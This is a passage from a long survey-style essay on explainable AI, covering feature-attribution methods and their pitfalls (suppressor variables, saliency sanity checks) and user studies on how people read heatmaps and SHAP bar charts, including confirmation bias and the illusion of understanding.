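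*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that one number per feature cannot represent even some very simple functions of correlated features, and proposes giving numbers to groups of features instead. In the kidney example, eGFR and creatinine would share a single bar, so the attribution would not be divided arbitrarily between them.

### Suppressor variables

Some features improve a model's predictions although they have no relation to what it predicts. Suppose a skin thermometer reads too high in warm rooms. A model that is trying to detect fever does better if it also knows the room's effect on the reading and subtracts it:

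f = x₁ − x₂

Here x₁ is the thermometer reading in degrees above normal and x₂ is the room's effect on it. If a patient has one degree of fever and the room adds two, the reading is 3 and the model correctly outputs 3 − 2 = 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), SHAP and integrated gradients both assign +3 to the reading and −2 to the room.

Statisticians call room temperature a suppressor variable here because it is not associated with fever but removes noise from a feature that is. The value of −2 is correct, but a reader who takes it to mean that warm rooms protect against fever is mistaken.

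Haufe, Wilming and colleagues argue that this is a fault in the methods themselves. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defines an important feature as one statistically associated with the prediction target. By that standard, many popular methods did poorly on test data with known answers. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives formulas for the attributions and finds that several methods cannot give a suppressor an attribution of zero when it is correlated with another feature. Showing only the highest-ranked features doesn't solve the problem, because a suppressor can be among them.

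Whether this is a fault depends on what the reader wants to know, and no single number can serve both a developer and a medical researcher. The developer needs to see the room's −2, because the model uses room temperature and will go wrong if the sensor breaks. The researcher is looking for causes of fever and therefore needs room temperature to have no importance.

The confusion can also lead to bad advice. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that explanations of how to change a prediction may recommend changing a suppressor, even though doing so has no effect on the real outcome. For example, if the room sensor's reading rises while the thermometer's stays the same, the predicted fever falls, but the patient does not get better.

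### Disagreement between methods

These examples make it easier to interpret Krishna and colleagues' finding that explanations of the same prediction typically agreed only weakly. At a dose of 3, the gradient is −2 and the SHAP value is +3, and both are correct. A user who sees both numbers may think one method is broken and look for the better one, or choose the number that fits what they already believed.

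Sarpong and Commey propose a sequence of checks before calling two methods contradictory. The researcher first checks that both methods explain the same output and use the same units, such as pixels or patches. The researcher then compares their baselines and how they treat absent features, and finally checks for error from sampling or from too few integration steps. A difference is a real disagreement only if it remains after all of these checks. Sarpong and Commey distinguish disagreement between two methods from the case where a single method gives different orderings on repeated runs with the same settings, which does indicate that the method is unstable.

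The checks would explain many disagreements, but to choose which number to use, a doctor has to specify what they want to know.

### Heatmaps that barely depend on the model

Unlike the attributions discussed so far, some heatmaps do not correctly describe any aspect of the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared heatmaps from image networks with the output of an edge detector, which outlines the shapes in a picture without using any network. Some of the heatmaps looked strikingly similar to the outlines.

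"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" proposed two tests. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and checks whether the heatmap changes. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a heatmap that stays the same cannot show what the original network had learned. The second shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network has learned no real connection between images and labels, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

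The gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation failed. Its heatmaps hardly changed even when every layer was random. Guided backpropagation sets negative gradient values to zero as they pass back through the network's ReLU units, which makes the heatmaps cleaner.

After the weights in several blocks of layers had been randomized, the integrated gradients heatmap still showed the outline of a bird. But the rank correlation between the attributions and the originals had fallen to about zero almost at once, because their signs had changed so much. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake the heatmap of a network trained on shuffled labels for a legitimate explanation.

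The outline survives because pixels that equal the baseline, like the panda's black patches, always get an attribution of zero. If the background and the baseline are both black, only the object can show up in the heatmap, whatever the model's weights are. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) confirmed that multiplying slopes by the input carries the input's structure into the heatmap. It also found that the conclusions about images do not transfer directly to text.

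#### Replies to the tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of pictures had influenced the outcome of the sanity checks. If a picture contains one digit on an empty background, a good heatmap for the trained network highlights the digit. A heatmap for a random network may highlight it too, since there is nothing else to highlight, so the similarity between the two heatmaps is weak evidence about the method.

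Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the heatmaps for a trained and an untrained network ought to differ. In one, each picture combined two small photographs, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the correct label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the untrained one, so it passed the test, as the plain gradient did. They agree that a heatmap must depend on the model, but doubt that the test is strict enough to separate good methods from bad ones.

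Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the test favors noisy methods such as the gradient. It gives a good score to heatmaps that change, and even a method that drew random dots would produce a completely different heatmap every time.

They also showed that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the lake stays irrelevant whatever the weights in the upper layers, and a faithful heatmap should still not highlight it. Many modern networks also have connections that skip layers, so part of the signal bypasses the random weights.

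When Binder and colleagues instead blurred parts of the image and measured the effect on the output, guided backpropagation clearly outperformed the gradient and integrated gradients. So did several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer. Several of the researchers had helped invent LRP, so they had a stake in the result, but the argument about noise is a mathematical proof that does not depend on that experiment.

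#### Later results

Researchers have also repaired methods that failed the sanity checks. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) compares the attributions for all labels and sets a pixel's attribution to zero when it does not favour the chosen label over the others. With this change, LRP and a method that multiplies the gradient by the input both pass. The same comparison would help with Rudin's husky and flute heatmaps, because a pixel could no longer count equally for both labels.

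Newer methods can still fail the randomisation test. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of an image network and found that SplitLRP's heatmaps stayed almost exactly the same, with a rank correlation of about 1.00. Given Binder and colleagues' objections, this is a warning sign but doesn't prove that the heatmaps don't depend on the model.

Whether a method passes this test can also depend on how researchers measure similarity. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compared heatmaps for 28 images before and after randomising a whole network. For the paper's own method, the rank correlation was −0.163, and the highest-ranked tenth of the image overlapped by only 10.9%, about what chance would produce. The paper counts this as a pass. The cosine similarity was 0.963, which looks like a clear failure, but the paper discounts it because smooth heatmaps tend to have a high cosine similarity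 whatever they highlight.

Sarpong and Commey treat the tests as necessary but not sufficient, which is reasonable if researchers randomise the whole network and use pictures with more than one object. A method that fails under those conditions is useless for finding out what a network has learned. Passing shows only that the method's heatmaps depend on the network in some way, which leaves a lot of room for error, as the drug example shows.

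### Stating what a value means

Two recent proposals try to make the meaning of an attribution explicit. The first, *Feature Attribution from First Principles* by Taimeskhanov and Garreau, starts by criticising the usual desirable properties. It then proves that any method that is complete, linear and gives zero to irrelevant features must return each feature's slope times its distance from the baseline, plus a remainder that can be large only if the model is strongly curved. For the drug at a dose of 3, the slope times the distance is −6 and the remainder is +9, so the attribution is +3.

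They keep linearity and drop the other properties. They start with the simplest model they can think of, which outputs 1 if the input lies inside a certain box and 0 otherwise. The researcher decides what the attribution for such a box should be. Since a sum of many small boxes can approximate any continuous model, linearity then determines the attribution for the whole model.

For two features between 0 and 1, one natural choice for the boxes makes the attribution of x₁ the model's average output when x₁ keeps its value and x₂ varies evenly over its range. For the model x₁² · x₂ at (1, 0.5), fixing x₁ at 1 gives an average output of 1/2, and fixing x₂ at 0.5 gives 1/6. These attributions do not add up to the output of 0.5, but the meaning of each can be stated in one sentence.

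Choosing a method in this framework generally means choosing which outputs to average and how to weight them. The framework makes this choice visible but gives little guidance on how to make it. The doctor could also still make the original mistake. With a single feature there is nothing to average over, so the same choice would give the drug an attribution equal to the output, which is 3 at a dose of 3 and 0 at a dose of 4.

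Sarpong and Commey's survey, from 2026, takes a more practical approach with a checklist of ten things that a study should report:

1. the model and the exact output explained
2. what counts as a feature, and any changes made for display, such as taking absolute values
3. the baseline
4. how the method treats absent features
5. the path or the sampling scheme
6. which mathematical properties the method has
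7. the approximation error and random seeds
8. the result of a randomisation test
9. one measure of faithfulness and one of stability
10. the known problems that apply

An example report for a credit model with 14 features fits into one paragraph. It includes the method (interventional TreeSHAP), the baseline (1,000 records from the training data), and a warning that income and the debt ratio have a correlation of 0.71, so their separate attribution values should be interpreted with care.

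Sarpong and Commey offer the list as a proposal, not an established standard. Following it would resolve many of the ambiguities described above, since a reader who knows the baseline and how absent features are treated can work out what the number measures. But few doctors would work this out from a technical report, and the ten items don't include the conclusion that researchers draw from the number. In the drug example, that conclusion could be "the model predicts 3 more at this dose than without the drug", which gives the doctor no reason to raise the dose.

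## How people read highlighted words, heatmaps and bar charts

Experiments on coloured words, heatmaps and bar charts have found that even when a display is accurate, readers' beliefs depend on more than the numbers it represents.

### Coloured words

If a heatmap colours two words the same shade of red, a reader should consider them equally important to the model. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested whether people do. They showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short sentences from online reviews, which an AI had supposedly classified by sentiment. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model on a scale from 1 to 7, giving 7,500 ratings in total.

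A computer picked every shade at random for each participant, instead of using a model's output. In a real heatmap, the strongest colours tend to fall on words like "amazing", so a high rating for "amazing" could come from its colour or its meaning. Randomising the shades separates these two effects. Schuff and colleagues add that a model's reasoning may make no sense to people, in which case an accurate heatmap should look senseless too.

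Nobody can say whether a medium red deserves a 4 or a 5, so the analysis could not count right and wrong answers. It looked instead for differences between the ratings of equally red words. The statistical tool was an ordinal generalised additive mixed model, which in outline is

perceived importance = f₁(colour) + f₂(word length) + f₃(sentence length) + … + the participant's own tendency

Each f is a smooth curve fitted to the ratings, and a flat curve means that the factor made no difference. The last term allows for people who give everything a high rating or react strongly to colour. Fitted cut-off points then divide the total into the seven ratings. A total between 3.29 and 5.15 gives a 4, and one between 5.15 and 7.1 gives a 5. A word with a total of 5.0 would therefore move from a 4 to a 5 if its length added 0.3.

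Colour had by far the largest effect on participants' importance ratings, so they did broadly read the heatmap. But ratings also rose with word length up to about eight characters, then fell. They were higher in short sentences, later in the session, for strongly positive or negative words, and for words among the reddest in their sentence.

Length probably matters because a longer word has a larger coloured area. The effect of sentiment suggests that some people answered the easier question of how important the word would be to them. One participant gave a red full stop a 3 because they could not see why a full stop would matter. I don't think comparing a word with others in the sentence is clearly a mistake, though, because some tools rescale the colours for every sentence, and the colours then show only how the words compare with each other.

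Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking model, then with 60 English speakers and real attributions from integrated gradients. A follow-up, *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023), used sentences from Wikipedia and analysed ratings from 64 people who saw random colours and 36 who saw SHAP values. The table shows which factors had a statistically significant effect on the ratings.

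| Factor | English reviews, random | German, random | English reviews, integrated gradients | Wikipedia, random | Wikipedia, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Position in the session | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sentence length | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Colour rank within the sentence | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sentiment of the word | Yes | Not tested | No | Not tested | Not tested |

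Word length was the only factor that had an effect every time. The evidence that people substitute their own opinion is weaker, because sentiment had an effect in only one of the two experiments that tested it, but participants' comments in the German experiment do show them doing this.

The follow-up mainly tested whether neighbouring words affect how important a word seems, for example whether a bright "New" makes readers think a pale "York" mattered more than its colour indicates. With random colours, a left-hand neighbour in the same phrase moved the rating of a moderately coloured word towards its own. Neighbours outside the phrase moved the rating away, so a word looked less important beside a brighter one. With SHAP values, the significant effect came from right-hand neighbours in the same phrase, and it could go in either direction. Neighbours mattered in each experiment, but which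 ones mattered and how varied, and Jacovi and colleagues describe their result only as a proof of existence.

#### Repairing the display

The 60 people in the integrated gradients experiment saw 50 sentences as ordinary heatmaps, 50 with bars above the words and 50 with corrected colours. The bars were all the same width, regardless of word length, and had a fixed top and bottom. The effect of word length disappeared when people saw the bars.

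The colour correction uses the statistical model from the first experiment to predict how far people will misjudge each word:

b = u(s, x) − u(s, x_ref)

Here u is the importance people are predicted to perceive, s is the shade, x is the properties of the word and its sentence, and x_ref is a fixed set of reference properties. A positive b means people are likely to overrate the word, so the software makes it paler. If b is negative, the software makes the colour stronger. It repeats this many times across the sentence, because changing one word's shade alters how the other words look by comparison.

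With corrected colours, ratings no longer drifted over the session, but word length distorted them in a different way. The drift wasn't significant with the ordinary heatmap in this experiment either, so there was little drift to correct. The evidence for using bars is stronger, but their benefit is limited. Most of the other effects remained with both displays, including the effect of colour rank, which Schuff and colleagues had expected the bars to reduce.

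### Heatmaps over photographs

People usually know what is in a photograph before they see a heatmap. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) propose that people start by expecting the AI to label the photograph as they would. People then compare the AI's heatmap with the ones they would draw to justify each possible label, and shift their guess about the AI's choice towards the label whose imagined heatmap is more similar.

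The theory states this as Bayes' rule:

P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) · P(c | x) / Σ p(e | c′, x) · P(c′ | x)

where x is the photograph, e the heatmap and c a label. P(c | x) is the reader's belief, before seeing the heatmap, that the AI chose c. The term p(e | c, x) measures how well the heatmap suits that label in the reader's eyes, and the sum runs over all the labels under consideration. The fit depends on the similarity s between the AI's heatmap e and the reader's own heatmap for the label, eᴾ:

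p(e | c, x) = λ · exp(−λ(1 − s))

s = Σ eᵢeᵢᴾ / (√Σeᵢ² · √Σ(eᵢᴾ)²)

The similarity is 1 if the heatmaps have the same pattern and 0 if they don't overlap. The constant λ sets how quickly the fit declines as the heatmaps diverge, and is the only number Yang and colleagues adjusted to match people's answers.

For example, a photograph of a toaster and a quill could be divided into three patches: toaster, quill and background. Suppose the reader thinks there is a 0.7 probability that the AI said "toaster" and a 0.3 probability that it said "quill". The reader would justify "toaster" by marking only the toaster patch, (1, 0, 0), and "quill" by marking only the quill patch, (0, 1, 0). The AI's heatmap is (0.75, 1, 0), which has length √(0.5625 + 1) = 1.25. Its cosine similarity is therefore 0.75/1.25 = 0.6 to the reader's marking for "toaster" and 1/1.25 = 0.8 to the marking for "quill".

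With λ = 5, the fit is 5 · exp(−2) = 0.68 for "toaster" and 5 · exp(−1) = 1.84 for "quill". Multiplying by the prior beliefs gives 0.47 and 0.55, so the probability of "quill" rises from 0.30 to 0.55/(0.47 + 0.55) = 0.54. The reader now thinks the AI is slightly more likely to have said "quill" than "toaster", although the heatmap also covers much of the toaster.

#### The experiment

Yang and colleagues used 89 photographs, 30 that a standard image network had classified correctly and 59 that it had misclassified. For each photograph, participants chose whether the AI had given it the true label or a plausible wrong one. A group of 41 saw no heatmaps, and their average answers served as the prior beliefs. Another 46 saw the AI's heatmaps. Two further groups, of 65 and 72, outlined the regions they thought mattered for the true label or the wrong one, and the averages of their outlines served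 as the imagined heatmaps.

Without heatmaps, people expected the AI to be right in 73% of trials, but it was right in only about a third. They may have projected their own judgement onto it or assumed that image classifiers are accurate. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

Heatmaps helped people notice the AI's errors, but not reliably. On photographs the AI had got wrong, the share of correct predictions rose from 33% to 47%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. On those it had got right, the share fell from 86% to 83%. Heatmaps made predictions worse for 33 of the 89 photographs.

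The theory's predictions for individual photographs had a rank correlation of .86 with how often people predicted the AI correctly. Much of this correlation could come from the prior beliefs alone rather than from people comparing heatmaps, since people did well whenever the AI was right and badly whenever it was wrong, with or without a heatmap. Yang and colleagues also had not planned this analysis in advance.

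Their planned comparisons with three rival models are more informative. In each, they fitted the models to 88 of the 89 photographs, predicted the one left out, and repeated this for every photograph.

| Rival model | How much larger its mean squared error was |
|---|---|
| Prior beliefs only, ignoring the heatmap | 0.014 |
| Heatmaps compared by adding up differences between pixels | 0.005 |
| A fit that does not steadily improve with similarity | 0.015 |

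All three differences were statistically significant. The first shows that people used the content of the heatmaps. The third alternative was easy to outperform because its formula treats a perfect match and a complete mismatch the same way. The pixel comparison is a more reasonable alternative, and the theory outperformed it only slightly.

The theory also describes an average reader, since different people supplied the prior beliefs, the drawings and the final answers. Researchers would have to collect new drawings to apply the theory to new photographs, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to scale.

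### Bar charts

Even when every feature has a clear name, the form of the chart matters. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) showed 438 people, mostly non-experts, one of six displays explaining the same loan decisions. All six listed the features in the same order, with the same contributions. Participants answered questions about the model's decision, the most influential feature, and which features pushed towards approval or refusal.

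Average comprehension scores were 41.2 for LIME's bar chart, 39.7 and 38.7 for two SHAP charts, and 36.3 for a coloured table. Scores were much lower for curves that show how the output changes with each feature (23.9) and for if-then rules (23.0). People evidently find it hard to infer the size and direction of a contribution when the display doesn't show them directly. But the test favoured the bar charts, because its questions were about exactly what they show. A question about the effect of a longer working week might have favoured the curves.

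#### How people reason with bars

*CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) studied how people use the bars after reading them. Twenty students thought aloud while using five features, such as a wine's alcohol and sulphate content, to predict whether an AI would label the wine "Type 1" or "Type 2". The students learned from feedback.

Some charts had signed bars, which pointed towards one type or the other. Suppose a wine's alcohol contributes 5 units towards Type 2, while its sulphates contribute 2 and its vinegar taint 1 towards Type 1. The net contribution is 5 − 3 = 2 units towards Type 2. Other charts showed unsigned importance, with only the contributions that supported the AI's prediction and without their direction. The unsigned chart for this wine would show only alcohol, and the reader would have to work out which type it supported.

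With signed bars, all the students came to use the same strategy. They added up the bars for each side, often looking only at the longest ones unless the result was close. With unsigned bars, they used several:

- Some looked at the features with the longest bars and recalled earlier wines with similar values.
- Others guessed each bar's direction from earlier examples, then added the bars up as if they were signed.
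- A few looked for patterns in the bars alone, such as "Type 1 whenever vinegar taint has a longer bar than alcohol", and ignored the wine's actual values.
- Some gave up on the bars and relied on the few features that had seemed to separate the types before, as students without any explanation did.

Looking for patterns in the bars alone is a mistake because a feature's importance depends on its value. A long bar for alcohol could come from a very strong wine or a very weak one, and the two may push the prediction in opposite directions.

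Bin Rawshan and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 335 people. Participants saw signed bars, unsigned bars or no bars, and worked with data on wine, personal income or forest cover. After ten training examples in each of two sessions, they predicted the AI's output for new cases, sometimes with the bars hidden.

| Training and test | Income | Forest cover | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed bars in both | 85.8% | 94.7% | 83.8% |
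| Unsigned bars in both | 80.1% | 61.7% | 65.4% |
| Signed bars in training, hidden at test | 79.7% | 56.6% | 66.7% |
| Unsigned bars in training, hidden at test | 73.7% | 58.6% | 69.1% |
| No bars at all | 68.4% | 58.0% | 61.3% |

Signed bars helped in every dataset. Unsigned bars were significantly better than no bars only in the income dataset, perhaps because people already know that more education tends to go with higher income and can work out the direction for themselves. Few people have similar expectations about how hillshade relates to forest type.

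The paper's detailed results don't support its claim that training with bars has a lasting benefit. Only one of six comparisons, the one for unsigned bars and wine, showed trained participants doing significantly better with the bars hidden than participants who had never seen any. For forest cover, the scores of people who had trained with signed bars fell from 94.7% to 56.6%, slightly below those of people who had never seen a bar.

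#### Simulating the reader

CoAX itself is a computer model that imitates these strategies. Its core is a theory of memory in which people predict a new case by recalling similar old ones. The weight of a remembered case is

S = exp(−αd + A)

where d is its distance from the new case, α sets how much distance matters, and A falls as the memory ages. CoAX drops memories that have faded too far. If it recalls two Type 1 wines with weights 0.6 and 0.2 and one Type 2 wine with weight 0.4, it predicts Type 1 with a probability of 0.8/1.2, or about 67%. The strategies differ in which features they compare, and the adding strategy turns the sum of the bars into a probability.

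Bin Rawshan and colleagues fitted each strategy to each participant's answers and kept the one that fit best. With unsigned bars, 37–39% of participants' sessions matched the adding strategy, depending on the dataset, and 18–37% matched the strategy of recalling wines, people or forests with similar values on the important features. The strategy that ignores the bars matched 22–35%, and the one that relies on patterns in the bars alone matched 3–7%. With signed bars, everyone whose answers were not best explained by guessing matched the adding strategy. The interviews had suggested no other strategy to include in CoAX for signed bars, so this is weaker confirmation than it may seem. Guessing best explained the answers of 14.2% of participants.

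CoAX fitted individual answers more closely than a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour method and a small neural network did. With signed bars, its average error (negative log-likelihood, where lower is better) was 0.31, compared with 0.43 for the best alternative. But CoAX did worse than the neural network and the nearest-neighbour method with signed bars on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises models with more adjustable settings because extra settings can improve the fit on their own. CoAX scored 25.7, the neural network 21.3 and the nearest-neighbour method 22.3 (lower is better). CoAX led only slightly on this measure with unsigned bars and with no bars.

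For income, the average accuracy of CoAX's simulated groups correlated at .988 with that of the real groups. The simulation used strategies and settings fitted to the same participants, so this doesn't show that CoAX would predict a new group as well. The task was also narrow, with five features and two possible outputs. The accuracy figures describe only the two-thirds of people who passed the questions about how to read the display, since the 165 who failed were left out.

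#### Questions the bars cannot answer

People who read a bar chart correctly can still draw wrong conclusions when they want information it doesn't contain. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about explanations of a model that scores applications for a higher credit limit. The participants generally understood what each explanation showed. When they needed information it didn't contain, they often made up a plausible rule for extracting it, without noticing. For example, some treated the shape of a feature's curve as evidence of how important the feature was. Xuan and colleagues call such explanations leaky, because reading them correctly depends on details that the explanations hide.

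Giving people more explanations, on a dashboard or through a chatbot, did not reliably correct these beliefs, because readers who think they already have the answer from a chart have no reason to look at another explanation. The researchers built a chatbot that first tells readers why the chart can't support their conclusion, then gives them an explanation that can answer their question. In an online study with 316 people, this chatbot significantly improved participants' ability to recognise unsupported conclusions for both SHAP bars and curves.

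### Consequences for semantic match

The experiments on coloured words, the theory of imagined heatmaps and CoAX deal with different steps in reading an explanation, so all three could be right. Schuff and colleagues measured how strong an attribution looks. Yang and colleagues modelled how people infer the AI's likely output from a heatmap, and CoAX describes the procedures people use to do the same with tables. They differ most on prior expectations, which are central for Yang and colleagues but play no part in the procedure of adding up signed bars. Showing people signed bars for an obviously wrong prediction could test whether expectations affect their reading there too.

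The word experiments matter for semantic match because they show that readers can misread attributions before connecting them to any concept. For example, a reader might conclude that a model relied more on "disappointing" than on "bad" when both had the same attribution and "disappointing" only took up more red space. Cinà and colleagues' test uses the computed attributions, so it would correctly reject this translation hypothesis. The mistake came from the display, so a bar chart might prevent it, but replacing the attribution method or retraining the model would not.

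Yang and colleagues' theory helps explain why a false translation can feel right. It holds that readers find a heatmap persuasive when it overlaps with the area they would have marked. That overlap depends only on the photograph in front of them, whereas semantic match also depends on which other photographs produce such a heatmap. In Rudin's example, the heatmaps for "husky" and "flute" both mark the dog, as most people would to justify "husky". The theory therefore predicts that someone who saw only the "flute" heatmap would conclude that the network had recognised a husky.

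The CoAX interviews confirm that people given signed bars predict the output by adding them up, as the doctor could with the 30% risk, so their accuracy is poor evidence of semantic match. The trials with hidden bars are a better test of what people learned about the model, and most of the advantage disappeared in those trials.

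## Confirmation bias and the false sense of understanding

Users may see hundreds of explanations over months of work, and each one that seems to make sense can strengthen a false belief about the model.

Cinà and colleagues give the example of a clinician who uses an AI to diagnose metabolic disorders from medical images. Some of the explanations highlight build-ups of fat in the liver. Fatty liver is a known metabolic condition, so the clinician recognises it and may assume the model does too. This assumption could raise the clinician's trust in the model and affect patients' care.

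Suppose the model responds to the grainy texture of images from one scanner. The hospital uses this scanner for most patients with suspected metabolic disease, and the texture is most visible in the liver. When these patients have fatty livers, their heatmaps highlight the fat whether the model responds to fat or to texture. If such a heatmap has a probability of 0.9 under both theories, ten in a row multiply the odds between them by (0.9/0.9)¹⁰ = 1, which leaves the odds unchanged. The clinician feels surer after ten patients but has learned nothing about which theory is right.

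A healthy liver that gets the same heatmap could refute the belief, and so could a fatty liver, imaged on a different scanner, whose heatmap highlights something else. If the healthy-liver result has a probability of 0.1 under the fat theory and 0.9 under the texture theory, a single case shifts the odds ninefold towards texture.

The clinician doesn't look for these cases because nothing seems wrong. A heatmap that highlighted the spine would have raised questions. Even if the clinician sees a false alarm on a healthy liver, they can explain it away by saying the model mistook normal tissue for fat, much as the *TrustNet* paper explained its stroke network's false alarms.

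This is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already expects. Cinà and colleagues credit the psychologist Peter Wason with first describing it, in 1960. Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. Many suspected a rule like "even numbers going up by two" and proposed triples such as 8, 10, 12, which fitted. The actual rule was any three increasing numbers, so they could find their mistake only by trying a triple they expected to fail, such as 1, 2, 3. Raymond Nickerson's 1998 review uses the term for biased interpretation of evidence as well as biased search.

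Two other effects are easy to mistake for confirmation bias. People can feel that they understand a model better than they do, even if they had no expectations about it. They can also trust a system because it offers explanations, whatever those explanations contain. A clinician with confirmation bias would be suspicious if an explanation highlighted the spine when they expected another region, but one who trusts any explanation would accept it.

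### Favouring explanations that fit

Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, tested for confirmation bias among 153 experts from the German property industry. The experts first estimated how much a flat's city, a balcony, and the share of Green voters in the district raise or lower its asking price per square metre. They then priced eight flats with no help, with an AI's predictions, or with predictions and SHAP values. Finally, they estimated these three effects again without help.

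SHAP values changed what the experts believed. Experts who saw them moved their estimates by €299 on average, compared with €165 for those who saw only predictions and €166 for those who had no help. But they learned more from SHAP values that had the same sign as their first estimates. Each extra €100 in a SHAP value was associated with a final estimate €47 higher when the signs matched and about €30 higher when they were opposite. For beliefs that experts held confidently, the figures were about €45 and €15. For less confident beliefs, the difference was not statistically significant.

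Bauer and colleagues argue that a rational learner would give a SHAP value the same weight whether or not it agreed with an earlier belief. That holds only if the learner already knows how reliable the AI is. An experienced estate agent who sees a negative SHAP value for a balcony has some reason to doubt the AI, so part of the difference in weight may be sensible caution. The experiment also measured beliefs about property prices, whereas the clinician is mistaken about the model.

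Their other experiment shows how agreement can do harm. In a game, 607 laypeople decided whether to keep 10 units of money or lend them to a stranger and get back either 20 or nothing. They saw ten of the stranger's personal traits. An AI then predicted whether the stranger would repay, and some participants also saw LIME bars for the traits.

Before getting any help, participants relied most on how agreeable the stranger was, a trait that LIME showed to be almost irrelevant. They gave it 45% less weight while the bars were visible, then went back to relying on it as before when the bars were removed. Participants also distrusted very competitive people from the start, and LIME's explanations supported this belief. The weight they gave to competitiveness rose and stayed high after the bars were removed.

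Participants who saw LIME explanations made the more profitable choice 57.5% of the time, compared with 63.1% for those who saw only predictions. They did worse mainly because they overruled 46.5% of the AI's favourable predictions about the most competitive borrowers, while the other group overruled 21.2%. The AI's predictions already accounted for competitiveness, so these participants were in effect counting it twice.

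There is little other evidence. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) set out to test whether counsellors feel more confident about a risk assessment when SHAP's top features match the causes they already believe in. Cinà and colleagues report that this field experiment also found confirmation bias, but in 2023 they described such research as scarce.

### Feeling that one understands

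Rozenblit and Keil first measured the illusion of explanatory depth with everyday devices. People rated how well they understood the devices, then lowered their ratings once they had to explain how they work. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) looked for the same effect in people who use SHAP.

Participants acted as private lenders and saw a model's estimates of borrowers' default risk. A table showed 16 loan applications, with each cell shaded red or blue according to its SHAP value. Participants could call up more applications or invent one and see what the model predicted. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7, where 4 meant knowing the relative importance of each feature and 7 meant also knowing how features interact. A moderator supervised 40 of them by video call, and another 107 took part on their own online.

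| Average rating after | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without explanations | Not asked | 4.33 |
| Exploring the SHAP values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering eight questions about its predictions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing the correct answers | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The clearest sign of the illusion is that supervised participants lowered their ratings after writing their explanations, before anyone had told them they were wrong. The online group's ratings barely changed until they saw their results. They had answered an average of 2.66 questions correctly, when guessing would give 1.86, so their lower ratings may simply be a sensible response to a poor score. They had also rated themselves at 4.33 before seeing any SHAP values, so SHAP added to their overconfidence but did not cause most of it. The illusion appeared again in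 later experiments with an AI that predicts whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving.

Chromik and colleagues suggest that SHAP encourages the illusion because people who can name a system's parts tend to think they know how it works. A lender who can list the seven features and has seen each one raise or lower a few predictions may not suspect that the features interact.

People can also overestimate what an explanation enables them to do. In preliminary results from *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021), people who saw Shapley values felt better able to change a model's decision, but when tested, they did about as well as people who had no explanation.

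### Trusting any explanation

In an experiment by Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed if given no reason, and 94% agreed if told the researcher was in a rush. When the researcher gave the empty reason "because I have to make copies", 93% still agreed.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried this with a mock-up of a diet app. Thirty people with an IT background, in three groups of ten, planned meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. One group got no explanations. Another got empty explanations, such as that the app needed her details because they were needed for the algorithm. The third was told that the app used her details to calculate calories and nutrients.

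Median agreement with "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations", on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3 without explanations, 4 with empty ones and 5 with real ones. On the other four trust questions, the medians for empty and real explanations were the same. When the app recommended salad for lunch, four people in each group given explanations, real or empty, chose it, and nobody in the group without explanations did.

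Eiband and colleagues had ten people per group and describe these results without testing them statistically. The "empty" explanations also contained some information. The one for meals promised the best result from the recommended dish, and all four people who chose the salad after reading it said they wanted the best possible result.

Other experiments suggest that people don't trust just any explanation. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but bogus explanations than when it gave none. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. A bad explanation can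 therefore reduce trust in a system, at least when people can tell that it is bad.

### Data scientists with planted errors

Professional training offers limited protection against confirmation bias and a false sense of understanding. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicts whether someone earns over $50,000 a year. Five used SHAP, and the other six used a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve per feature and so needs no separate explanation method.

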